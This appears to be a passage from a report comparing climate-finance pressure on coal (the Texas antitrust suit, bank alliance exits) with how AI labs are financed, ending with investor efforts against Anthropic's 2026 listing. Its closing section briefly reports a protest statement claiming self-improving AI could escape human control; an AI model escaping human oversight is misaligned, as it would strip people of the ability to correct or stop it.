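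Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The three firms manage other people's money, much of it in index funds, so they own shares in nearly every large listed company. According to the complaint, they together held about 30% of Peabody Energy, the largest US coal miner, and similar stakes in several of its competitors.

The states' theory depends on the same investors owning several competitors. Suppose two coal companies each sell 100 million tonnes a year at $40 a tonne, and each tonne costs $30 to produce. The price rises by $1 for every 10 million tonnes that disappear from the market. The companies' yearly profits, in millions of dollars, would be:

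| | Company A | Company B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only A cuts output by 10% | 990 | 1,100 | 2,090 |
| Both cut output by 10% | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2,160 |

Company A loses money if it cuts output alone. An investor that owns equal shares of both companies gains even if only A cuts, and gains more if both do. Power stations and their customers pay for these gains through higher coal prices.

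Under US antitrust law, competitors may not agree to restrain trade, and investors may not use their shares to substantially reduce competition. An investor that holds shares purely as an investment has some protection from the second rule. The states argue that the three firms lost that protection by joining climate groups, publicly promising to reduce emissions and then pressing the coal companies to produce less. Concern for the climate would not be a defence, because the legal test is about competition.

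Critics applied the same theory to the bank alliances. Banks compete to lend, so if they agreed to lend less to oil companies, they would be restricting the supply of credit, much as a cartel restricts the supply of coal.

The usual defence is that there was no agreement. Each firm decided for itself whether to join a climate group and how to vote its shares, and each NZBA member set its own targets. Firms that face the same risks often act alike without colluding. Sastry and colleagues found that NZBA members lent to polluting industries much as other banks did, which also supports the defence. But ineffectiveness alone would not make an alliance lawful, because courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whether or not it works.

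On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed part of the case but let most of it go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) reports that he found coordination plausible because of allegations that the three firms had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met the coal companies' managers and voted the same way on disclosure.

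In ruling on the motion to dismiss, the judge assumed that the states' factual claims were true and decided only whether they would amount to a violation. The court has not found that the firms colluded, or that coal output fell because of them. Still, asset managers could no longer expect a quick dismissal, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had filed a statement supporting the states' main arguments.

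Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026, by which time the coalition had grown to 13 states, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*. Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million, less than $3 for every million dollars it manages. ESG Dive reports that Vanguard admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to keep its US businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment aims. It also promised not to sell shares, or threaten to, to change companies' behaviour, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), and to let more of its clients decide how to vote their own shares. Vanguard has therefore given up much of its ability to influence companies by selling or voting.

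BlackRock and State Street have continued to contest the suit. Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reports that State Street called it "baseless and without merit" after Vanguard settled. In March 2026 the two firms asked the judge to dismiss the claims based on electricity buyers, arguing that these buyers are too far removed from the coal market. The states opposed the request in April, according to the docket summary in Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The central question of whether there was an agreement is still unresolved, pending a trial or another settlement.

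The antitrust theory created a dilemma for climate alliances well before any judge had considered it. Bank exits from coal worked best when the rules were precise and covered most of the industry's lenders, but a precise rule that competing lenders adopt together looks a lot like an illegal agreement. In 2022 Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign whose standards the financial alliances followed, tried to require members to stop supporting new coal projects. Several large US banks considered leaving over the legal risk. The campaign softened its wording, and the financial alliances then stopped requiring members to meet its standards. Letting each bank set its own targets was legally safer, but it was also one of the main reasons the pledges achieved so little.

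### The exits

The table lists in order the main departures from the bank and insurance alliances and from two investor groups. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) asked investment firms to align their portfolios with net-zero emissions, and Climate Action 100+ organised investors to press about 170 of the largest corporate emitters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Vanguard leaves NZAM |
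| March to July 2023 | Munich Re, Zurich, Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and others leave the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which then stops requiring targets |
| February 2024 | The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street leave Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock transfers its membership to its international arm |
| April 2024 | The insurers' alliance closes |
| 6 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave the NZBA |
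| 9 January 2025 | BlackRock leaves NZAM, which suspends its work four days later |
| 17 January 2025 | The Federal Reserve leaves the NGFS, and Canada's large banks begin to leave the NZBA |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks begin to leave the NZBA |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave the NZBA |
| 3 October 2025 | The NZBA closes |
| 29 October 2025 | NZAM drops its net-zero requirement |

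The insurers left first, although most of them were European. Munich Re said it could not pursue its climate goals within the alliance without serious antitrust risk. Insurers may also have been in a weaker legal position than banks. A few large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, dominate the reinsurance market, and a mine without insurance usually cannot get a loan. An agreement among insurers could therefore have harmed coal companies more than one among banks, and would have been a more obvious target for a lawsuit.

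The six largest US banks left the NZBA within five weeks, between the November 2024 election and President Trump's inauguration. No court had ruled against a climate alliance by then, but the election had changed who would run the Justice Department and the bank supervisors. Texas had also sued the asset managers nine days before Goldman Sachs left, so the timing does not show whether the banks left because of the election, the lawsuit or both.

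After that, each exit made it harder for other members to stay. Critics had fewer banks left to attack, and the remaining banks gained less from an alliance that no longer included the largest ones. Banks that compete with American banks for oil and gas clients also had a commercial reason to follow them out of the alliance. The alliance relaxed its temperature rule in April 2025 to try to keep members, but HSBC, one of its founders, left in July.

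On 27 August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) announced that it had paused its work while members voted on turning it from a membership body into a set of guidelines. They approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) notes that banks can still use its guidance on setting targets. The asset managers' initiative survived but no longer asks members to commit to net zero by 2050, a change it attributed partly to differences between jurisdictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

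The Federal Reserve said it left the NGFS because the network's work had spread to subjects outside the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. Antitrust law was not the issue, since supervisors do not compete with one another. Two other federal bank supervisors soon left as well, and in October 2025 all three agencies withdrew the climate risk principles they had issued for large banks.

### What Texas paid to exclude banks

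The campaign also had costs for the states that ran it. When a city issues bonds, a bank called an underwriter usually buys them all and resells them to investors. If fewer underwriters compete, the city has to offer a higher interest rate. After Texas's laws took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters left the state's municipal bond market. They had handled about 35% of the debt, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*.

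*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) compared cities, school districts and other public borrowers that had relied on the five banks with those that had not, before and after the laws. It estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. That is 0.9% to 1.7% of the amount borrowed, spread over the lives of the bonds, or roughly 9 to 17 basis points a year if the money is outstanding for ten years on average.

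That increase is far larger than the half a basis point that Berk and van Binsbergen estimate for share divestment. Texas borrowers had lost a third of their market's underwriting within months, and the remaining banks could not immediately replace it. Coal companies had the same difficulty when their main banks adopted exit policies.

The estimate covers two laws, though people often quote it as the cost of protecting the oil industry. The second law, Senate Bill 19, bars public contracts with companies that discriminate against the firearms industry. Financial Advisor's *Texas's Wall Street Showdown Over Gun Laws Costs Taxpayers Hundreds of Millions* attributes the withdrawal of JPMorgan and Bank of America to that law. The study is therefore good evidence of the cost of excluding large banks, but weaker evidence of the cost of SB 13 alone.

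Texas officials rejected the findings. In 2024, when two Democratic members of Congress asked about the cost of the laws, the comptroller, Glenn Hegar, called the studies they cited "erroneous and fundamentally flawed", according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas, Oklahoma clap back at attacks on anti-ESG laws*. Hegar argued that many things affect a bond's cost, including its size, its credit quality and the sharp rise in interest rates. He also pointed to the more than $9 billion the state collected in oil and gas production taxes in the 2023 fiscal year.

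Rising interest rates affected both groups of borrowers, so they explain little of the difference between them, unless the borrowers that used the biggest banks also tended to issue the kinds of bonds that rising rates hit hardest. The tax revenue is relevant only if the laws protected it, and to show that, Hegar would need evidence that banks' climate policies had threatened Texas's oil output. The eight-month period is a more important limitation. It is long enough to show what happens when underwriters leave suddenly, but other banks may have filled more of the gap later.

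A second study, for a foundation linked to the state's chambers of commerce, put the economic cost of the laws at nearly $700 million in 2024. In InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says*, Garrett said he was slightly surprised at how close the study's figures were to his own. *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working* (Isaac and Ginn, 2024) gave a more detailed reply to the study. The main figures, published by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, show that on corrected data underwriting cost $6.38 for every $1,000 of bonds in 2022 and 2023, compared with an average of $6.03 from 2015 to 2021.

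This is a serious criticism of the chambers' study, which reported that underwriting costs more than doubled, but it has little bearing on Garrett and Ivanov's estimate. Underwriting costs are the bank's fee, while Garrett and Ivanov measured the interest that borrowers pay investors. An extra 35 cents per $1,000 on $32 billion comes to only $11 million. A city could pay almost the same fee as before and still pay much more interest because fewer banks bid for its bonds.

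### Fossil fuel finance after the exits

Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a report by a coalition of campaign groups, is the main yearly count of bank finance for fossil fuels. It adds up the loans that the world's 65 largest banks make to fossil fuel companies and the bonds and shares they underwrite, adjusted for how much of each company's business is in fossil fuels. The total was $906 billion in 2025, up 8% from 2024, according to Terra Daily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*. About three-fifths of the banks increased their financing and 26 reduced it. JPMorgan provided the most, $58.2 billion, up 12.5%.

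The timing of the increases doesn't fit well with the exits being their cause. The previous edition of the report put the total for 2024 at $869 billion, $162 billion (23%) more than in 2023, and the large US banks were NZBA members until December 2024. The increase after they left was much smaller.

The increase in 2025 may also be smaller than 8%. An 8% rise implies a 2024 total of about $839 billion, so the campaigners must have lowered their earlier figure by some $30 billion. Compared with the 2024 figure they first published, finance grew by only 4%. The banks provided $8.7 trillion over ten years, an average of $870 billion a year, so 2025 was slightly above average even before adjusting for inflation.

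Demand from borrowers explains at least part of the rise. Interest rates fell in 2025, which encouraged companies to refinance old debts, and the count includes refinancing. US companies approved an unusually large amount of new capacity to export liquefied natural gas. Electricity demand was growing, partly because of data centres, and utilities planned new gas power stations to meet it. Little of the extra money can have gone into drilling for oil, since worldwide investment in oil supply fell that year, according to the IEA.

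Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. French banks provided about $16 billion in 2025, a total that has been falling for several years, while JPMorgan's rose. Staying in the alliance may have restrained French banks, but their decline began long before the US banks left, and they face stricter supervisors and have fewer American gas companies as clients. Société Générale also disputes the campaigners' data, saying they don't reflect its reduced support for oil and gas production.

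Money did not move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The same 65 banks slightly increased their finance for sustainable energy in 2025 but still provided much more for fossil fuels, according to Sustainability Online's *Major banks financing fossil fuels more than sustainable energy, says Reclaim Finance* (2026).

### Policies kept and dropped

Banks' published policies changed more clearly than their lending. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), published in October, assesses 36 large banks and finds that they have lowered their overall climate ambition over the past three years, and that some have cancelled commitments, targets and policies. Target-setting for individual sectors peaked in 2022 and 2023, and none of the banks assessed over the past three years set a new target for 2030 this year.

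That last finding is weaker evidence of retreat than the cancellations, because a bank that set its 2030 targets in 2022 has no need to set them again. Most of the 36 banks still have targets for oil and gas, electricity, steel and cars, but few have them for metallurgical coal, chemicals or food. The gaps are therefore mostly in sectors for which the banks had never set targets.

Thirty of the banks call climate change a key risk, but only seven, all European, disclose the assumptions they use to measure it in their accounts. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a bank that has dropped its targets has also stopped managing the risk.

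The campaigners' count of bank policies, reported by ESG Dive, is similarly mixed. Of the 65 largest banks, 44 had a coal policy in 2025, down from 46 a year earlier. By May 2026 only 34 had a policy on oil and gas, and eight had removed or weakened theirs. In Canada, RBC and Scotiabank dropped their 2030 targets, and Scotiabank also dropped its 2050 target. North American banks retreated furthest. According to RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026* (2026), 12 of the 15 large ones no longer place any meaningful limit on oil and gas lending, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have dropped their commitments not to fund coal and Arctic drilling.

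### How much there was to lose

The simplest explanation for the small change in lending is that the pledges had never restrained it much, so banks could leave the alliance without changing their loans. TPI Centre's *85% of banks are still open to financing new coal* (2024) was published in October 2024, two months before the first large US bank left the NZBA. It also found that only 8% of the banks had committed to ending project finance for new oil and gas fields, and that none had committed to phasing out all coal finance in line with a 1.5°C limit.

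This also helps to explain why the alliances collapsed so quickly. Membership brought banks better ESG ratings and some goodwill, but after November 2024 it also brought a real prospect of lawsuits and lost public contracts. A bank that had reorganised its lending around a pledge would also have had to consider the work of undoing that, but most had little to undo.

The argument has limits, though. Many targets were for 2030, and the best study of NZBA members' lending only covers the period up to September 2023, so nobody will find out whether the alliance would have held its members to those targets as the deadline approached. Without the alliance's annual reporting requirement, it will also be harder to tell which banks are still reducing their financed emissions.

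The loss of coal policies is more serious, because they had measurable effects and the net-zero pledges did not. A bank can adopt and keep a coal policy without consulting its competitors, which makes it much safer under antitrust law than a joint commitment. Most of the 65 banks still have one. But the federal "fair access" policy threatens these policies, because it treats a single bank's refusal to serve a lawful industry as possible discrimination. Current US supervisors are therefore most likely to challenge the most effective voluntary restriction on coal finance.

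## How AI development is financed, compared with coal and oil

Coal companies needed loans and had little profit to spend instead, so they suffered when banks withdrew. Most investment in AI comes from four very profitable technology companies, which until recently could pay for it out of their own earnings. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent AI laboratories, depend much more on selling new shares, and other companies borrow heavily to build data centres. A withdrawal of capital would affect these three groups differently.

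### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, more than the IEA expects the world to invest in oil and coal supply in 2026. Some of the companies' spending is unrelated to AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

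A company's free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its capital spending. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Their operations still covered all of their investment, before any dividends or share buybacks, but in the latest quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027. The increase of about $270 billion would be more than four times their remaining free cash flow. Unless their income grows very fast, they will have to use their savings or borrow.

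Companies this size can borrow easily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single sale in October 2025. Like the large oil companies, these firms could reduce their payouts to shareholders if lenders turned them away.

Much of the future spending is also under contract. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments for equipment, energy and other things, and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. More expensive capital next year would not cancel those contracts.

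### Laboratories that sell new shares

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was raising money again by October. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, describes a round of up to $30 billion from Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors in the United Arab Emirates. Dina's sources called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI does not expect to go public until 2027 (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*).

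*OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by early December OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of what was now a $20 billion round and had extended the deadline. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) had given a higher total three weeks earlier, so one of the two figures may include promises as well as payments. The investors holding back seem to object to the price, and they can now compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published its accounts.

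Anthropic, which makes Claude, had no shortage of willing buyers when it listed on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

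Anthropic needs new money less urgently than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that, before the IPO, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, puts its cash at $112.4 billion, perhaps because the two sources count short-term investments differently.

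It has also promised to buy a great deal of computing power, though accounts of its filings disagree about how much:

- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure.
- PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives a total of $518 billion over the next decade, most of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.
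- Mowshowitz arrives at roughly $800 billion.

The totals probably cover different sets of contracts, but every total shows that Anthropic owes large fixed sums for years to come, much like a borrower.

Some of the laboratories' suppliers are also their investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and offers a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A supplier gets part of its investment back as sales, which gives it a reason to fund a laboratory that other investors avoid.

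These links also mean that adding up the three groups' funding can count the same money more than once. A laboratory may pay an investor's money to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company may then spend it on a data centre.

### Builders that borrow

Some companies borrow to build data centres and then rent them out. CoreWeave, for example, borrows to buy Nvidia chips, with the chips and its customers' contracts as collateral. Part of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Outsiders know less about these loans than about bonds, because the funds do not have to publish the terms.

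A cloud company can also set up a separate company for a single project. Fitzgerald describes how Meta has done this for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta provides 20%, about $8 billion, and outside investors and lenders provide the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana, and the rent will repay the investors and lenders.

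On paper, these two projects depend on outside money as heavily as a new coal power station does, but if lenders refused the project companies, Meta could probably build the data centres itself. The $33 billion is less than a quarter of what Meta plans to invest in 2026 alone, so Meta could borrow the money in its own name.

A builder whose main tenant is a laboratory has no such protection. Its lenders rely on rent that the laboratory may be able to pay only if it keeps raising money. If investors stopped funding the laboratory, the builder's lenders would probably stop lending too. Cloud companies also depend on independent builders to some extent. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered capacity late.

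### Coal's weaknesses, applied to AI

The table compares each of the three groups against the conditions that made coal vulnerable. The last row covers coal's poor profits, which also helped the banks' policies work. The entries are inferences from the coal evidence and from how each group raises money, because the withdrawal they concern has not happened.

| Condition | Cloud companies | AI laboratories | Indebted data-centre builders |
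|---|---|---|---|
| They need outside money | Little so far, but more each quarter | Yes at OpenAI, less so at Anthropic | Yes, mostly debt |
| Few others can replace the funders | No, they can sell bonds all over the world | Partly: few investors have billions to spare, but suppliers and state-linked funds do | Partly: banks, private credit funds and rich tenants can all step in |
| A lender can write a precise rule | Hardly, since one bond pays for everything the company does | Yes, by naming the companies | Partly, since a data centre can change tenants |
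| Outsiders can check compliance | Yes for who buys the bonds, no for what the money pays for | Yes for a listed company, poorly for private rounds | Poorly for private loans |
| The assets last for decades | Buildings do, chips do not | No, mostly rented computing | Buildings do, chips do not |
| Profits are weak | No | Yes at OpenAI, less clear at Anthropic | Often, after interest |

The indebted data-centre builders most resemble coal companies, but they matter less than coal's owners did because a cloud company that wants the capacity can often finance it directly. Withdrawing finance from the builders would probably delay some data centres and lead cloud companies to finance others themselves.

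The cloud companies are the hardest to influence through finance. Barclays was able to cap the share of revenue that its clients earned from coal because coal sales are easy to identify. Amazon uses AI in its shops, its warehouses and its cloud business, so a bank would struggle to work out how much of its revenue comes from AI. A bank that refused to lend to Amazon at all would lose one of the world's safest borrowers and have little effect on the company.

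A bank or pension fund could easily write a precise rule restricting finance for AI laboratories, because there are few enough to name each one. The difficulty is that other investors might supply the money instead.

### Selling AI shares

Berk and van Binsbergen's divestment formula also works for AI shares. An extra term allows for AI shares being more volatile than the market:

rise in required return ≈ market risk premium × (relative volatility)² × (1 − ρ²) × d × γ/(1 − γ)

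As before, d is the targeted companies' share of the market, ρ is their correlation with other shares, and γ is the share of wealth that divests. The premium is again 6%. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions. Suppose that AI companies, including the cloud companies and the chip makers, make up 30% of the market, have a correlation of 0.8 with other shares and are 1.3 times as volatile as the market. If investors with 2% of all wealth sell, the result is

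6% × 1.69 × 0.36 × 30% × 0.0204 = 0.022%

or 2.2 basis points. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the central case | Rise in required return |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 basis points |
| AI is 15% of the market | 1.1 basis points |
| AI is 45% of the market | 3.4 basis points |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 1.2 basis points |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 4.0 basis points |
| 10% of wealth divests | 12 basis points |
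| 33% of wealth divests | 54 basis points |
| 50% of wealth divests | 110 basis points |

The central result is about five times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure for dirty companies. Most of the difference comes from the lower correlation. On these assumptions, divestors would need to hold about 48% of all wealth to raise the required return by one percentage point, compared with 82% for dirty companies.

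Nearly half of all wealth is still far beyond any campaign's reach. Many of the investors most likely to join also own a lot of technology shares, because sustainable funds tend to favour companies with low direct emissions.

Targeting only the laboratories changes little. If they made up 2% of the market, had a correlation of 0.5 with other shares and were three times as volatile as the market, the same 2% of investors would raise the laboratories' required return by about 1.7 basis points.

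Buying shares to vote them, as Berk and van Binsbergen recommend, would also be difficult at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Amazon's converted notes carry no votes.

The formula works for listed shares but not for private funding rounds. It assumes that many investors each hold a diversified portfolio and will buy slightly more of a share when its price falls. In a private round, a few investors negotiate over large stakes that they may be unable to resell for years. If one of them refuses to invest, the laboratory has to find another with billions available, and the formula can't predict whether it will succeed.

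### Why short-lived chips blunt a higher rate

A higher cost of capital hurts quick projects less than slow ones, and most AI hardware wears out quickly. The yearly charge on an asset is the level payment that returns its cost over its life and gives investors the return they require. For an asset that costs 100 and lasts n years, at a cost of capital of r, it is

100 × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

| Life of the asset | Yearly charge at 7% | Yearly charge at 8% | Increase |
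|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24.39 | 25.05 | 2.7% |
| 20 years | 9.44 | 10.19 | 7.9% |
| 40 years | 7.50 | 8.39 | 11.8% |

If an asset costs 100 and lasts five years, 20 of the yearly charge repays the purchase price, whatever the cost of capital. If it lasts 40 years, only 2.5 does, and the rest is return to investors. Raising the cost of capital from 7% to 8% therefore causes a percentage increase in the yearly charge that is more than four times as large for a 40-year coal power station as for a five-year chip.

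A data centre falls between the two. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the extra percentage point raises the yearly charge on the equipment and data centres together by 4%. If the chips become obsolete after three years instead of six, the effect is even smaller.

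Share divestment would add almost nothing to the cost of AI servers. At a 7% cost of capital, the yearly charge on $1 billion of servers with a six-year life is about $210 million. If the owner funds them entirely with equity, divestment would add roughly $140,000 a year, based on the central estimate that it raises the cost of equity by 2.2 basis points.

The calculation suits a company that buys chips and rents them out immediately. It is less reliable for a laboratory that spends money on research today and hopes for profits much later. A profit of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth 50.8 today if the cost of capital is 7%, and 46.3 if it is 8%, a fall of 9%. A laboratory's long-term plans may therefore be more sensitive to the cost of capital than its hardware purchases are. But investors who hope that a laboratory will multiply their money are unlikely to be deterred by a rise of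 one percentage point.

### When a laboratory cannot raise the money

Rationing or cutting off capital should affect an AI company much sooner than a coal power station, because servers have shorter lives. Once built, a coal power station can run for decades without new capital. An AI company whose servers last six years has to replace about a sixth of them every year just to maintain its capacity, and it needs still more to keep up with its rivals.

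A laboratory that spends more than it earns also has a deadline. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and earned $13 billion. A laboratory with the same annual spending and income, and $30 billion in the bank, would lose $21 billion a year and run out of money after about 17 months. It could postpone that by spending less on research and on training new models, which is what someone who wanted to slow AI development would hope for.

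To cut off funding, investors would have to refuse to buy shares at any price, because an AI company can easily bear a lower one. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, the buyers get 1.6% of the company. If a boycott halved the valuation, they would get 3.1%. Existing shareholders would dislike giving up another 1.5% of the company, but OpenAI would still raise $20 billion.

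Whether a joint refusal by investors limits a laboratory's funding depends on how many others could take their place. Suppose ten investors can each put up to $3 billion into a $20 billion round. If three refuse, the other seven can still cover the full round, since they have up to $21 billion to invest. If a fourth refuses, the round falls $2 billion short, and each further refusal adds $3 billion to the shortfall. Rickman and colleagues' model of bank lending has the same kind of tipping point.

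Anthropic could keep operating for much longer than OpenAI. With the proceeds of its IPO, it should have roughly $190 billion to $210 billion. If it owes $518 billion for computing, in equal instalments over ten years, it could make the payments for nearly four years without earning anything. If it owes $800 billion, it could make them for about two and a half years. It also has growing revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

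A boycott of Anthropic would therefore have had more effect before its IPO than it could now. As a listed company, Anthropic can also sell more shares to the public, including to individuals a campaign would not reach. OpenAI has not yet gone public, but it probably will soon.

### Where finance has more hold over AI than over coal

AI is in some ways an easier target than coal or oil because AI laboratories raise much of their money by selling new shares, which are a minor source of funds for fossil fuel companies. If a boycott had forced Anthropic to sell at $70 a share, the bottom of its planned range, Anthropic would have received about $69 billion instead of $81 billion for the same number of shares.

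The sums are also large enough to limit the number of possible investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in May, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). CONSOL Energy's new lenders committed an average of $21 million each, and a laboratory would need about 3,000 commitments of that size to replace such a round. Realistically, it has to turn to the biggest asset managers, technology companies and state-linked funds, which are few enough for campaigners to list.

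That list of investors is discouraging, though. Amazon wants to sell computing power, and Nvidia wants to sell chips. State-linked investors may want influence over an important technology, or just a share of the profits. They don't answer to the public opinion that swayed university endowments and some European banks, which puts them in much the same position as the Chinese banks that still finance Chinese coal.

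The small number of leading AI companies makes a boycott easier to monitor, but it also means that a laboratory that ran short of money would lose its customers, researchers and chip orders to a handful of strong rivals. Google and Meta develop their own AI models and can pay for them out of other businesses. If investors cut off only the independent laboratories, much of the work would probably move to companies like these. Slowing AI development as a whole would require restricting the cloud companies' capital too, and they need outside investors least.

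## Efforts to restrain AI through investors and lenders

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 was the clearest opportunity so far for investors to withhold money from an AI laboratory over the technology's risks. A city pension official and a union-linked investor group asked for a delay, and officials from five states demanded an explanation, but the listing went ahead. There have been few other attempts to restrain AI through finance, and hardly any organised divestment like the sale of fossil fuel shares by universities and churches.

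### Requests to delay Anthropic's listing

In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked him to postpone the company's IPO. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first. Anthropic had raised many of these concerns itself. According to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026), Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow its work on the most advanced models.

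Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais*. But the city had less than $10 million in Anthropic, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. Selling that stake would have made no difference, though refusing to buy new shares might have mattered slightly more. If the funds had planned to put 1% of their money, or $3.3 billion, into the offering and then stayed away, other investors would have had to buy an extra 4% of the shares on offer. Anthropic would almost certainly have found those buyers, since it sold its shares above the planned price range.

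Levine repeated his warning in early November and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). He had made a similar complaint in May about SpaceX, which also develops AI. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine State Comptroller DiNapoli and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026) describes a joint letter from three public pension investors with more than $1 trillion between them. They objected to how much power SpaceX's managers would have over shareholders, not to AI risk. Pension officials must act in their members' financial interest, so they can defend a complaint about voting rights more easily than one about the future of humanity.

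SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also asked two of the underwriters, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, to postpone the listing. On 10 November it sent prospective investors a letter urging caution. Underwriters were a sensible target, because a company can hardly sell $81 billion of shares without large investment banks. But a bank that withdrew alone would have lost its fees to a rival, and neither bank stopped the sale.

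Shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed the company to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to go public, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). Texas had much more leverage over BlackRock than these officials had over Anthropic, since it could withdraw state money and refuse contracts.

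Some people who worry about AI have invested in AI laboratories instead of avoiding them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both fund work on AI safety, and both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. The usual defence of such investments is that someone else would have supplied the money, and that a sympathetic shareholder may have some influence. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly advise investors to hold shares in polluters and try to influence them. But Anthropic's outside shareholders mostly lack such influence, because the founders control the company. Critics say Anthropic's stock market listing will test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

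### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the best-known protest against the listing. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and say that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power". They do not ask anyone to sell Anthropic's shares, refuse to buy them or vote them in a particular way.

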